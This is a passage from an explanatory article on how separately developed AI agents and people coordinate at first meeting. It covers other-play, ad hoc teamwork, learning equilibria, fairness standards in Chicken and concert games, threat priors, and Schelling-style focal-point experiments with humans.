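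A second game shows another limitation of other-play. It has three rounds, and in each of the first two the agents gain 1 by matching on either of two levers and lose 1 otherwise. In the third, one agent has a task of its own worth 1. This task makes the agents distinguishable, so after a first-round mismatch one can switch to its partner's lever while the partner stays put. Other-play learns to do this because it guarantees a match in the second round and brings the expected total to 2. But which agent should switch is arbitrary, and it differed between training runs, so agents from separate runs earned only 0.90 together. If agents guessed again after a mismatch and repeated their choice after a match, they would earn an average of 1.5 with any partner that did the same. Other-play never learns this strategy because the strategy earns less than 2 in training, and a tie-breaking rule cannot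 select a strategy that no run has learned.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that developers should instead share only high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, not its code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Each developer would then build the algorithm independently. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal version to future work. They also allow that some ways of breaking ties could be acceptable, such as a rule recommended by a central authority or a bias towards simple strategies shared by all developers. Hayler and colleagues later tried something close to this proposal. They gave language models a few principles of coordination in plain language, which helped in some games but made the models too cautious in others.

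### Which relabellings should count

The strategy that other-play learns depends on which relabellings the developer includes. According to Muglich and colleagues, other-play with no relabellings is the same as self-play, while other-play with every possible rearrangement of strategies teaches the agent the best response to a partner who acts at random. The lever game shows why including every rearrangement is a mistake. If training shuffled all ten levers, including the odd one, the partner would seem to pull each lever with probability 1/10. The 0.9 lever would then have an expected payoff of 0.09 and each of the others 0.1, so the agent would abandon the only lever on which it could reliably coordinate.

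Harsanyi and Selten's theory can also include too many symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues compare it informally with other-play on the two-round game with ten levers. In Harsanyi and Selten's framework, a symmetry can relabel the second round separately from the first, so a lever that both players have just pulled no longer stands out. The players therefore guess in both rounds, for an expected total of −1.6. Other-play keeps the names fixed within an episode, so the players can use the first round to coordinate in the second, which raises the expected total to −0.7.

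However, ordinary symmetries can miss some relabellings that turn one best strategy into another. Suppose two agents earn 1 immediately if both choose A, or 1 a step later if both choose B. Swapping A and B is not a symmetry, because the rewards arrive at different times. But the totals are the same, so self-play may settle on either. Muglich and colleagues therefore define a broader class, expected return symmetries, which includes this swap and any other relabelling that turns the best self-play strategies into equally good ones. The strategies must also include some random exploration, so that the definition covers situations that perfect play would never reach.

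If the game also had an option C that paid 0.9 when both players chose it, other-play with the broader class would choose C, just as it chooses the odd lever, whereas with ordinary symmetries it would choose A or B. The drawback of the broader class is that it ignores the difference in timing, which two developers might both have used to settle on A.

Agents can learn these symmetries from their own training runs, without a developer supplying them. Muglich and colleagues report that separately trained agents playing the card game Hanabi averaged 21.64 out of 25 with the learned symmetries and 8.61 with the ordinary ones. But the method still fails on the two-stage lever game, because no relabelling of levers turns repeating into switching. Developers can't fix this by choosing relabellings to suit a particular game, because picking a set that leaves only one strategy would amount to agreeing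 on the strategy itself.

In some games, agents have nothing to coordinate on even after training has removed every arbitrary habit. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses cases where several objects remain interchangeable within an episode by giving agents shared attention as an additional signal. This restores something like a focal point, which arises during play and does not require the agents to share names for the objects.

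### Partners who were not trained to meet strangers

Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner's developer is trying to solve the same problem. Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, doesn't assume this and requires an agent to perform well with a given population of partners, such as an existing team of football-playing robots, even if those partners coordinate poorly with newcomers. Hu and colleagues note that ad hoc teamwork researchers usually also let the agent learn about its teammates as they play, whereas a zero-shot agent has no time to adjust its strategy.

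The two approaches lead to different choices of lever. If the population consists of separately trained self-play agents, each pulls one of the nine levers with a reward of 1 rather than the lever with a reward of 0.9. The best response is therefore to pull one of the nine, and Treutlein and colleagues expect an ad hoc agent to choose among them at random. The table gives the average reward for each pairing.

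| Average reward | Self-play partner | Ad hoc partner | Other-play partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play agent** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Ad hoc agent** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Other-play agent** | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Other-play is thus the worst choice when an agent's partners use self-play and by far the best when they use other-play. If a share s of potential partners use other-play and the rest spread evenly over the other nine levers, pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9s on average and pulling one of the nine earns (1 − s)/9. The 0.9 lever is better once s exceeds about 11%. A forecaster therefore can't predict how a well-designed agent will play without knowing what its developer expected other developers to do.

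### What a forecaster needs to know

In the lever game, a forecaster who knows that both developers used other-play can predict both agents' choices and their reward. If both developers used self-play, the forecaster can't predict which levers the agents will pull, but can be 89% confident that they will pull different ones.

The two-stage game is harder to predict. Suppose two agents matched in the first round and the forecaster wants to know whether they will match in the second. The third row below assumes that each developer trained many pairs of agents, and that random networks favour repeating 20% of the time, as in the experiment.

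| What the forecaster knows | Probability of a second match |
|---|---|
| Both developers used other-play | 0.50 |
| Both also broke ties, with the same random network | Nearly 1 |
| Both also broke ties, each with a different random network | 0.68 |
| How each agent plays with its own training partner | 0 or 1 |

A forecaster who knows the algorithm completely may therefore predict the outcome no better than chance, while watching each agent separately can be enough to predict it correctly.

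Settings that seem technical can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. When Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with other-play, agents with the simplest neural networks coordinated almost perfectly across separate runs, but coordination got worse as the networks became more complicated. Many algorithms also include a small bonus for acting unpredictably during training. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that, in Hanabi, a bonus weight of 0.01 gave the highest self-play scores but very low cross-play scores. Raising the weight to 0.05 lowered self-play scores only slightly and brought cross-play scores almost up to the same level. A forecaster who knew the algorithm but not the bonus weight could not have predicted whether two agents would coordinate.

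Working out the answer from the rules can also be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a game's symmetries is in general as hard as finding the symmetries of a network of points and lines, and nobody knows an efficient method that always does this. Even when the players know the symmetries, finding an equilibrium that respects them in a game with shared rewards is as hard as solving a broad class of optimisation problems, usually tackled by gradually improving a candidate solution.

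A forecaster can avoid this analysis by training many agents with the same algorithm and counting the strategies they learn. Treutlein and colleagues did this for both of their lever games in about three days on a 2017 laptop. The same approach requires far more computation in larger games. According to *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, a single training run for two-player Hanabi took more than 40 hours on a modern graphics processor, and a five-player run took more than 100.

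## Separately built agents whose interests differ

The agents in the previous section shared a reward, so neither developer cared which lever they matched on. Companies that build agents to negotiate for them will usually prefer different deals. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Jesse Clifton (2020) asks how such agents could avoid damaging conflicts. He argues that even if every principal (the person or company deploying an agent) wants a fair outcome, their agents may aim at different equilibria or start from different beliefs about each other.

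### The learning game

Clifton treats deployment as a game between the principals. Each principal makes one move, choosing a learning algorithm, and the resulting agent acts for it from then on. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) distinguishes this learning game from the base game that the agents play. A move in the learning game is a rule, σ, that maps everything the agent has observed so far to the policy it will follow next. If the principals choose σ₁ and σ₂, principal 1's payoff, V₁(σ₁, σ₂), is its agent's long-run average reward.

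The pair (σ₁, σ₂) is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could do better by choosing a different algorithm. For principal 1, this means V₁(σ′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative σ′. Agents can learn an equilibrium of the base game without their algorithms forming a learning equilibrium, because a principal might have gained by deploying a more stubborn agent that pushed its partner into a different equilibrium.

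A learning game usually has many equilibria, so the principals need a way to rank them. Clifton uses a welfare function, a formula that combines the principals' payoffs into a single score, for instance by adding them up. Ideally, the principals would deploy a learning equilibrium that maximises a welfare function they all accept. Each would then regard the outcome as fair, and none would have a reason to switch to another algorithm.

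### Two fair plans that end in a crash

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Clifton uses an asymmetric version, in which the drivers stand to gain different amounts. In the payoffs below, the values for outcomes where only one driver swerves follow from the averages he reports. The 0s and −10s are illustrative.

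| Asymmetric Chicken | 2 swerves | 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 2 |
| **1 goes straight** | 5, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the same two players play this game repeatedly, player 1 can guarantee an average of at least −1.5, and player 2 at least −1, by always swerving. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, every achievable pair of averages that gives both players at least these amounts is the outcome of some equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players follow a schedule of moves that produces those averages, and each punishes the other for departing from it.

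Several of these equilibria could be considered fair. If the players take turns to swerve, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. If player 1 swerves in 12 rounds out of every 19 and player 2 in the other 7, both average about 0.9. Player 2 might demand even more, on the grounds that it can hold player 1 to −1.5, while player 1 can only hold player 2 to −1.

Suppose player 1's developer trains its agent to take turns and player 2's developer trains its agent to seek equal payoffs. If its partner breaks the schedule, each agent goes straight in every later round.

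1. In round 1, both schedules tell player 1 to swerve, and it does.
2. In round 2, player 1 goes straight because it is player 2's turn to swerve. Player 2 also goes straight, because its schedule has player 1 swerving for the first 12 rounds. They crash.
3. Each has now seen the other break the schedule, so both go straight in every later round and crash every time.

Each agent plays its part in an equilibrium and follows a defensible standard of fairness. Shorter punishments would reduce the damage, but after each one the agents would return to the same incompatible schedules. A forecaster who knew both schedules could predict every crash.

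*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing can happen in a wider class of repeated games. Two agents can each follow a policy that maximises some welfare function and still, from some round onwards, earn no more than they would against an opponent trying only to minimise their payoffs.

### Threats and beliefs about commitment

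The other problem Clifton raises is the choice of priors, the beliefs that agents hold before they have evidence about each other. In his example, one agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target. The target can't tell whether the threatener is bluffing or has committed itself to carrying out the threat if the target refuses.

Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in, 100 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, and nothing if it refuses a bluff. If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability p, it expects to lose 100p by refusing, so it gives in only if p is above 0.2. A threatener that can commit itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in, so it has to estimate p.

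| Threatener's estimate of p | Target's actual p | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The threatener commits and the target gives in |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The threatener does not commit |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | The threatener does not commit, though the target would have given in |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat |

The last row is the worst outcome for both agents, and it happens because the threatener overestimates p. If both agents use the same prior, and both know this, only the first two rows are possible. The threatener then correctly predicts the target's response and never makes a commitment it will have to carry out.

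A common prior doesn't protect the target from extortion, since the target still gives in and loses 20 if the shared value is 0.3. It also prevents threats from being carried out only if the threatener knows the target's payoffs. Suppose both agents use 0.1, but the threatener wrongly believes that the target would lose 300 if the threat were carried out. The threatener then expects the target to give in, because losing 20 is better than an average loss of 30. The target's average loss from refusing is actually 10, so it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

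Clifton sees no reason to expect agents from different developers to share a common prior, though economic models often assume one. Many priors may be reasonable, and an agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network that nobody chose directly. Evidence may not bring the agents' beliefs together either. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* argues that data may not be enough to tell apart different models of another agent. For example, if every previous target gave in, the threatener's record looks the same whether it was committed or bluffing, so two agents could study that record and still disagree about p.

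### Experiments with different notions of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers train agents towards different standards of fairness. They point out that conflicting interests do not always lead to conflicting standards. In the battle of the sexes, the players' positions are mirror images, so any impartial standard recommends tossing a coin that both can see. But impartial standards can differ in what they recommend in an asymmetric version, where two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

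| Standard | What it maximises | Recommended play | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The lower payoff | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product of the payoffs | Each concert half the time | 3, 1.5 |

In the experiments, agents played this game repeatedly. One group learned to maximise the sum of the payoffs, and another to maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs over 40 training runs.

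| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same training run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The result in the last row follows almost directly from the design, because one agent always chooses Bach, the other always chooses Stravinsky, and neither can respond to a partner with a different standard.

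The results for a second algorithm, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), are more informative because the researchers did not give it a standard of fairness. Each LOLA agent takes into account how changes in its own policy will affect what its partner learns. Some runs settled on always choosing Bach, others on always choosing Stravinsky, and others on alternating. Agents that had trained together averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, while agents from separate runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. These averages imply that agents chose the same concert about 90% of the time with their training partners and about 45% of the time with agents from other runs. LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect but there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

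Stastny and colleagues also built a more complex game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins can be collected only if both agents arrive together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Other coins are for one agent alone. The agents get the highest combined reward by always collecting the joint coins, but under a standard that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent may sometimes take a coin of its own. The researchers scored each pairing from 0, for complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under whichever standard the outcome fitted better.

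When a utilitarian agent met an inequality-averse one, the score was 0.12 with the roles one way round and 0.92 with them reversed. This is probably because agents clash only when each holds the standard that favours itself. If the disadvantaged agent is inequality-averse, it takes coins of its own, and its utilitarian partner treats this as defection and punishes it. With the standards swapped, the advantaged agent would make a concession, but its partner never seeks one. A forecaster would therefore need to know which agent holds which standard, not just that the standards differ.

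The developer's training objective doesn't perfectly predict an agent's standard either. In the concert game, some agents trained to maximise the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs.

### The cost of being flexible

An agent could avoid some of these failures by accepting more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues built agents that start with one standard from a list and pick again at random if their partner seems to be following a different one. They punish only behaviour that fits none of the listed standards. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. In the coin game, the score for the pairing of a utilitarian agent with an inequality-averse one rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did.

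But a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. The earlier draft shows this with agents that announce which standards they accept and then choose at random from those they both accept. The table below gives the payoffs in the concert game when each agent either insists on the standard that favours it or accepts both.

| | 2 insists on equality | 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **1 insists on the highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
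| **1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The principals face another game of Chicken. Each wants its own agent to insist and the other's to be flexible, and the worst outcome occurs when both agents insist. Flexibility therefore moves the problem of selecting an equilibrium from the agents to the principals. When the players' interests don't conflict, a player loses nothing by accepting every option.

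*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) offers an explanation for why several algorithms that try to steer their partner's learning, as LOLA does, fail in Chicken. They behave roughly like a leader who moves first and expects the other player to adapt, which goes badly if both players do it. In the paper's alternative, an agent searches for a welfare function that works well against an unknown opponent by trying several and favouring those that earn more. This search takes repeated trials, so it helps less with an agent's opening move against a stranger.

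### Would knowing the partner be enough?

In the comments on Clifton's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that talk of equilibria and priors obscures a simpler difficulty, which is that an agent's best action depends on its partner, and the agent may not know who its partner is. Clifton agreed, but replied that principals, unlike most players, can coordinate in advance to make sure their agents know who they are dealing with. Shah answered that principals who could coordinate that fully might as well deploy a single agent. Another commenter thought that principals might be able to agree on some things but not on every situation their agents could meet.

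Shah's explanation fits the Chicken example, because player 1 would have swerved if it had known player 2's schedule. He also noted that outcomes should be relatively good even if only one agent knows its partner. But that agent may have to accept the partner's terms, so each principal has a reason to make its own agent stubborn.

Some evidence also suggests that knowledge on both sides may not be enough. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes experiments with agents that could see into each other's decision-making and anticipate each other's learning. The agents reliably cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, each tried to steer the other towards the equilibrium it preferred, and they had much more difficulty reaching a good outcome and sometimes ended up with the worst one.

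### What principals would have to agree on

Principals who agreed to maximise a particular welfare function would also have to agree on how to measure their payoffs. If player 2's payoffs in the concert game were three times as large, Bach would give the players 4 and 3 and Stravinsky would give them 2 and 6. Stravinsky would then be best by the utilitarian standard and Bach by the egalitarian standard, the reverse of before. The Nash standard avoids this problem, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant doesn't change which outcome has the highest product. But the principals would still have to agree on what each player would get if they failed to agree, because the Nash standard depends on it.

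Even then, several plans may maximise the same welfare function. Clifton and Riché acknowledge this in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* and adjust training to select one. In Chicken, two agents that both want to take turns will still crash if each expects the other to swerve first.

The agents also need compatible ways of recognising a breach. In their 2020 experiments, Clifton and Riché built agents that cooperate until a statistical test suggests that the partner isn't learning to maximise the pair's total reward. The test assumes that a cooperative partner uses one particular learning method, so it could wrongly flag a partner that pursued the same goal with another. Even when both agents used the same method, the researchers had to adjust the test for cases where two routes to a coin were equally short, because a harmless choice between them could look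 like defection.

To prevent the failure in the threat example, the principals would also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Clifton suggests that they could agree on how to measure the fit between a belief and the evidence that both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the belief that fits best. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report would not work, because the target gains by understating p. The proposal still assumes that the agents understand their situation in the same way, and Clifton notes that they might model it as different games. Stastny and colleagues list as a limitation their own assumption that agents know each other's rewards.

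Agreeing on all of this for every situation is probably unrealistic. Clifton more modestly proposes that principals agree on a bargaining procedure, and on a method for forming shared beliefs, for their agents to use only in the highest-stakes encounters. The agents would also need to recognise such encounters, and Clifton leaves open how they would decide when to use the shared method for forming beliefs.

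## Experiments with people

People rarely make agreements as detailed as the ones Clifton describes, but strangers often coordinate anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling used a set of informal questions to show how well they can do it. Economists have since repeated the exercise with paid subjects to find out how people coordinate and when they fail.

### Schelling's questions

When Schelling asked a group of people his question about where and when to meet in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. His respondents came from around New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might well have answered differently.

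He also asked people to name heads or tails, with the goal of matching a partner. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Two of them picked at random would match 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who each tossed a coin. In another question, two people had to divide $100 by writing down separate claims, and both would get nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

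Some of the questions gave the players slightly different interests. In one, matching on heads would pay player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails would pay A $2 and B $3. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so most Bs accepted the smaller prize. A random A and a random B would match 58% of the time. In another, three players, called A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in an order of their choice. They would win money only if all three orders were the same, and the player whose letter came first would get the most. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC. All three would agree on that order about 55% of the time, compared with a 3% chance of agreeing on any order if everyone chose at random. The Cs had the most to lose from alphabetical order but chose it most often. Schelling commented that players who need a signal to coordinate can't be choosy about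 where it comes from.

Schelling's samples were small and his respondents were not playing for real money, but their answers suggest that people look for something other than their own favourite.

### From picking to coordinating

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this suggestion by putting the same open-ended questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group could give any answer they liked, and their answers did not affect their earnings. The 90 people in the other group were each paired with an unknown partner and earned more for each answer that matched their partner's. The table shows the most common answer in each group.

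| Task | People who simply picked | People who tried to match |
|---|---|---|
| Name a day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| Name a positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| Name a colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| Name a flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |
| Call a coin toss | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |

Two people who each chose a day of the year at random would match once in 365 attempts on average. Two people from the group that tried to match would both name Christmas Day about one time in five.

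The most common number and colour changed when people needed to match a stranger, so those who liked 7 or blue must often have set that preference aside. A forecast based only on people's preferences would have got both the number and the colour wrong.

Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out. It has primary salience for people if it comes to mind when nothing depends on their answer. It has secondary salience if they expect it to come to mind for others. It has Schelling salience if it seems the obvious answer to someone looking for a way to coordinate. The number 1 plausibly has Schelling salience, because it is the smallest positive number and there is no largest one. The results rule out primary salience as a full explanation, but they don't show whether secondary or Schelling salience explains the choices. People may have chosen 1 because they thought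 others would pick it anyway.

Experimenters have also found that people coordinate more often when they can name anything than when they must choose from a short list. This may be because a rule can have a clearer answer in the larger set. For example, the rule "choose the extreme" picks out 1 among all positive numbers, but it could mean either 1 or 9 if the options are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9.

### Measuring coordination

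Percentages for the most common answer leave out matches on other answers. The coordination index includes them. It is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over all the options. The numerator counts the ordered pairs of people who match, and the denominator counts all ordered pairs.

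Suppose ten people choose among red, blue and green, and seven choose red, two blue and one green. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of people, 7 × 6 = 42 match on red, 2 × 1 = 2 match on blue and none match on green, so the index is 44/90, or 0.49. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index averages 1 if everyone chooses at random. Here it is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, and it would be 3 if everyone had chosen the same colour.

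The index says nothing about which option a group favours, and so it can't predict how members of different groups will do together. Suppose a second group of ten has seven people who choose blue, two who choose green and one who chooses red. Its index is also 0.49. But a member of the first group and a member of the second match with probability

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.23,

which is worse than the 0.33 they would get by guessing. This is the same difference as the one between self-play and cross-play.

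### Two explanations

Some theories assume that people reason about each other in a small number of steps. In level-k theory, a level-0 player picks whatever stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but players at each level expect to meet a mixture of all lower levels. In both theories, people coordinate because they have roughly correct beliefs about what a naive player would pick.

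According to the theory of team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. Game theory usually assumes instead that each player predicts what the other will do and responds to that prediction.

Level-k theory and team reasoning can predict different choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose two players must choose the same place from Venice, Paris, Rome and Slough, an industrial town west of London. Of people who simply pick, 35% choose Venice, 33% Paris, 30% Rome and 2% Slough. A level-1 player tries to choose the most popular place, but the top three are so close that it is hard to tell which that is. If level-1 players' guesses are spread evenly over the three cities, they match only a third of the time. No player at level 1 or higher chooses Slough, because none has a reason to expect others to choose it.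 A team reasoner looks for a rule that would produce a match and notices that Slough is the odd one out, so two players who both follow the rule "choose the odd one out" always match.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used this kind of disagreement to test the theories, in one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. As *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* describes them, the experiments involved around 50 participants and used 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Participants answered under one of three instructions:

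- Pick: choose any option.
- Guess: say what a randomly paired participant would choose.
- Coordinate: try to choose the same option as the partner.

The guessing instruction helps distinguish between two explanations that the earlier experiment left open. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people trying to coordinate will favour the options that pickers or guessers favour. People reasoning as a team may instead converge on an option that is rare under the other two instructions.

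The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* later sorted the answers by the features that could make them stand out, and its results fit these findings. People in Amsterdam tended towards extreme options when picking and guessing, but when they tried to coordinate, they shifted towards options that were the only ones to lack some property, and matched more often. People in Nottingham used most of the other features but not this one. However, a language model did the sorting, so the categories may not be the ones participants had in mind.

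The two sets of questions were different, so the contrast does not show that Dutch and British people reason differently. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. This makes forecasting harder than if either theory had explained all the results, because predicting the answer to a new question requires predicting how people will approach it as well as knowing what they would pick.

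### When people look for a common rule

In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) later studied when people reason as a team. They used games with three equilibria in which each player chooses a single action. Players cannot tell two of these equilibria apart, because they are equivalent, and team reasoning always recommends the third. Team reasoning was more common when the third equilibrium gave the players more equal payoffs than the others, and less common when it was worse for both players than either of the others.

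The following payoffs illustrate the two cases.

| | Match on option 1 | Match on option 2 | Match on option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Third option is more equal** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 7, 7 |
| **Third option is worse for both** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |

In the top row, a player who expects the partner to choose at random chooses the option that gives that player 10. The partner reasons the same way and chooses a different option, so they fail to coordinate. If both look for a rule that suits them both, they choose option 3 and get 7 each. The equal payoffs make this option easy to notice.

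The bottom row is a smaller version of the lever game. A player who expects a random partner chooses one of the options that pay 10, and two such players get only 5 on average. Team reasoning recommends option 3, as other-play would, but the results suggest that people find it harder to act on this reasoning when it means giving up a higher payoff. Two agents trained with other-play would therefore be easier to predict in this game than two people.

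Choosing the best response to a random partner can also look like team reasoning. If one option pays both players 10 and the other pays both 5, a player who expects the partner to choose at random picks the first option, and so does a team reasoner. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that this simpler account could explain much of the data on coordination games, and uses new games designed to distinguish the two. Coordinating on a payoff-dominant equilibrium is therefore weak evidence of how the players reasoned.

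### Unequal payoffs

Schelling's respondents mostly coordinated on heads, even when it favoured one of them. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that paid players coordinated much less successfully. Two people each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. The table shows what happened as the payoffs, in dollars, became less equal. The chance of a match is the probability that a randomly drawn first player and a randomly drawn second player made the same choice.

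| Payoffs on X | Payoffs on Y | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5, 5.10 | 5.10, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Adding a ten-cent difference between the players' payoffs lowered their rate of coordination from well above chance to well below it, because most players chose the option that was better for their partner. When the difference was a dollar, most chose the option that was better for themselves, so they again often failed to coordinate.

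Level-k reasoning can explain the reversal. Suppose a naive player chooses the option with the higher payoff for that player 52% of the time.

1. With a difference of ten cents, a first player who reasons one step ahead expects the second player to choose X with probability 0.52. X is then worth 0.52 × 5 = $2.60 and Y is worth 0.48 × 5.10 = $2.45, so the first player chooses X. By the same reasoning, the second player chooses Y.
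2. With a difference of a dollar, X is still worth $2.60 to the first player, but Y is now worth 0.48 × 6 = $2.88. The first player chooses Y, and the second player chooses X.

Team reasoning does not easily explain this pattern. The payoffs for X and Y mirror each other, so a pair looking for a common rule could still have chosen X because it comes first in the alphabet, as most players did when the payoffs were equal.

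Slightly unequal payoffs made coordination harder even with a more memorable label. In a questionnaire about two Chicago skyscrapers, with imaginary payoffs of $100 each for a match, 90% of people chose the Sears Tower over the less famous AT&T building. When each building was worth $101 to one player and $100 to the other, only about 60% of people in each role chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of a match fell from 82% to about 52%.

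These experiments suggest that results from pure matching games may not apply well to systems that act for different principals, because the payoffs to such systems will rarely be exactly equal. A forecaster who had measured how strongly the players favour X with equal payoffs would have predicted that they match about 64% of the time. That prediction would have been badly wrong when ten cents depended on the choice.

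### Large groups

Coordination can also fail when everyone wants the same thing. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff in cents was

60 + 20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 10 × (own number).

Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, and the equilibrium at 7 is payoff dominant. But a player who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1.

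Of 107 players in seven groups, 31% chose 7 in the first round, 2% chose 1, and the rest chose numbers in between. No group's lowest number was above 4. The groups kept playing, and players learned their group's lowest number after each round. By the fourth round the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth 72% of players were choosing 1.

Group size explains much of this. If each of 15 other players independently chooses 7 with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them do is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. Choosing 7 is risky even for someone who trusts each of the others almost completely. When pairs who stayed together played the same game, most reached the best equilibrium.

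The first round is the better guide to a first meeting, and its results are mixed. A forecaster would have struggled to predict any one person's choice, but could have predicted quite confidently that a large group would fail to coordinate on 7.

### Strangers from different cultures

Most of these experiments paired people from the same university or city. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) recruited more than 1,000 people online, mostly from India and the United States. The game had two equilibria with very unequal payoffs and a third with equal payoffs but a slightly lower total. Participants in India more often chose the strategies that led to unequal payoffs, while participants in the United States more often chose the equal split. People predicted the choices of others from their own population more accurately, coordinated with them more often,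 and earned more when paired with them. Pairing people across the two countries is a human version of cross-play, and it led to the same kind of loss, though these pairs still coordinated some of the time.

Populations share natural languages, which Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021) describe as a cultural code that makes it easier for people to exchange information and do business. Knowing the same words also helps people guess which words others will think of, and statistical models of first moves can use this regularity.

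A closer personal relationship does not reliably help people coordinate. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) reports all three effects in pure coordination problems. Closeness could do harm by giving two friends too many options, such as a favourite café as well as the famous landmark that strangers would choose.

### What to check in AI systems

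People's play at a first meeting is most regular when they share a culture, reason in similar ways, and know both things about each other. Researchers can test two AI systems for each of these conditions.

**Overlapping culture.** The same options should stand out to both systems. A tester can show each system the labels many times, tell it to pick one, and measure how often an answer from one system matches an answer from the other. Checking that each system is consistent is not enough, because two consistent systems can still favour different options. The test should use the labels the systems will meet in practice, because systems that agree about colours may not agree about street names. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, for example, people did better than the language models on the Nottingham questions but not on the Amsterdam ones.

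Both systems should reason similarly, so that they move from what they would each pick to the same final choice. The instructions to pick, guess and coordinate can test this too. If one system chooses the most popular city and the other chooses the odd one out, one will go to Venice and the other to Slough, even if they started with identical preferences. A tester should also repeat the questions with slightly unequal payoffs, since systems that match when the payoffs are equal may both give way, or both insist, when the payoffs differ.

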